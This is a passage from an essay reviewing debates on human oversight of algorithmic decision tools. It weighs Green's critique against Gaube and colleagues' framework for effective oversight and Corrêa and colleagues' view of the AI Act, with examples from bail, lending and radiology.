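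The public review that Green proposes takes time, and voters or their representatives may still approve a bad tool. The proposal also requires evidence only from those who want to introduce an algorithm, although people deciding without one make mistakes too. It would be fairer to have the agency compare the proposed arrangement with its current practice, ideally in a trial before full adoption.

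### Conditions for effective oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that oversight fails easily. They warn that a poor design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. But they argue that oversight can work if an organisation plans it deliberately. Overseers must be able to recognise when to step in and have enough control to do so. They need training and motivation, a system that gives them useful information about its risks and uncertainty, and an employer that gives them time and clear responsibilities.

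The standard for successful oversight depends on its goal. The least demanding goal is for a person to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Detecting individual errors is harder. Complementarity, where the person relies on the AI only when it is right and the two together outperform either alone, is harder still. People may therefore still be able to take over from a system that has broken down, despite evidence that they rarely achieve complementarity. This only partly answers Green, because bail, lending and hiring mostly require people to detect errors in a system that appears to be working.

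Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight across several people. In their example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans, and a radiologist reviews its findings for each patient. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, safety officers watch for a decline in the model's performance, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model. Unequal treatment of groups can often be seen only across many cases, so the people who review overall results are better placed to find it than someone who handles one case at a time.

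In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise the AI Act's provisions on human oversight for lacking rules on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long oversight should last. They still see a strong case for human oversight, partly because a person can show empathy and consider someone's circumstances.

Supporters of human oversight also value it because it allows the law to hold a person responsible when it cannot hold an AI system liable. Green sees this as a way to shift blame to front-line staff. The disagreement would matter less if people and agencies were each liable for what they controlled. A caseworker could then be held responsible for ignoring an obvious error, and the agency for mistakes caused by its cut-off, its approval rules or the few minutes it allowed for each case.

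The framework is a proposal that grew out of discussions at an expert seminar in 2025, and it does not test whether oversight designed this way reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues write that researchers do not yet fully understand the conditions for successful oversight, and they leave open what to do when effective oversight is impossible. Green argues that in that case an agency should not use the promise of oversight to justify adopting the tool. A court that decides bail by telephone within minutes would meet few of the framework's conditions, and would have to change its hearings before it could count its judges as a safeguard.
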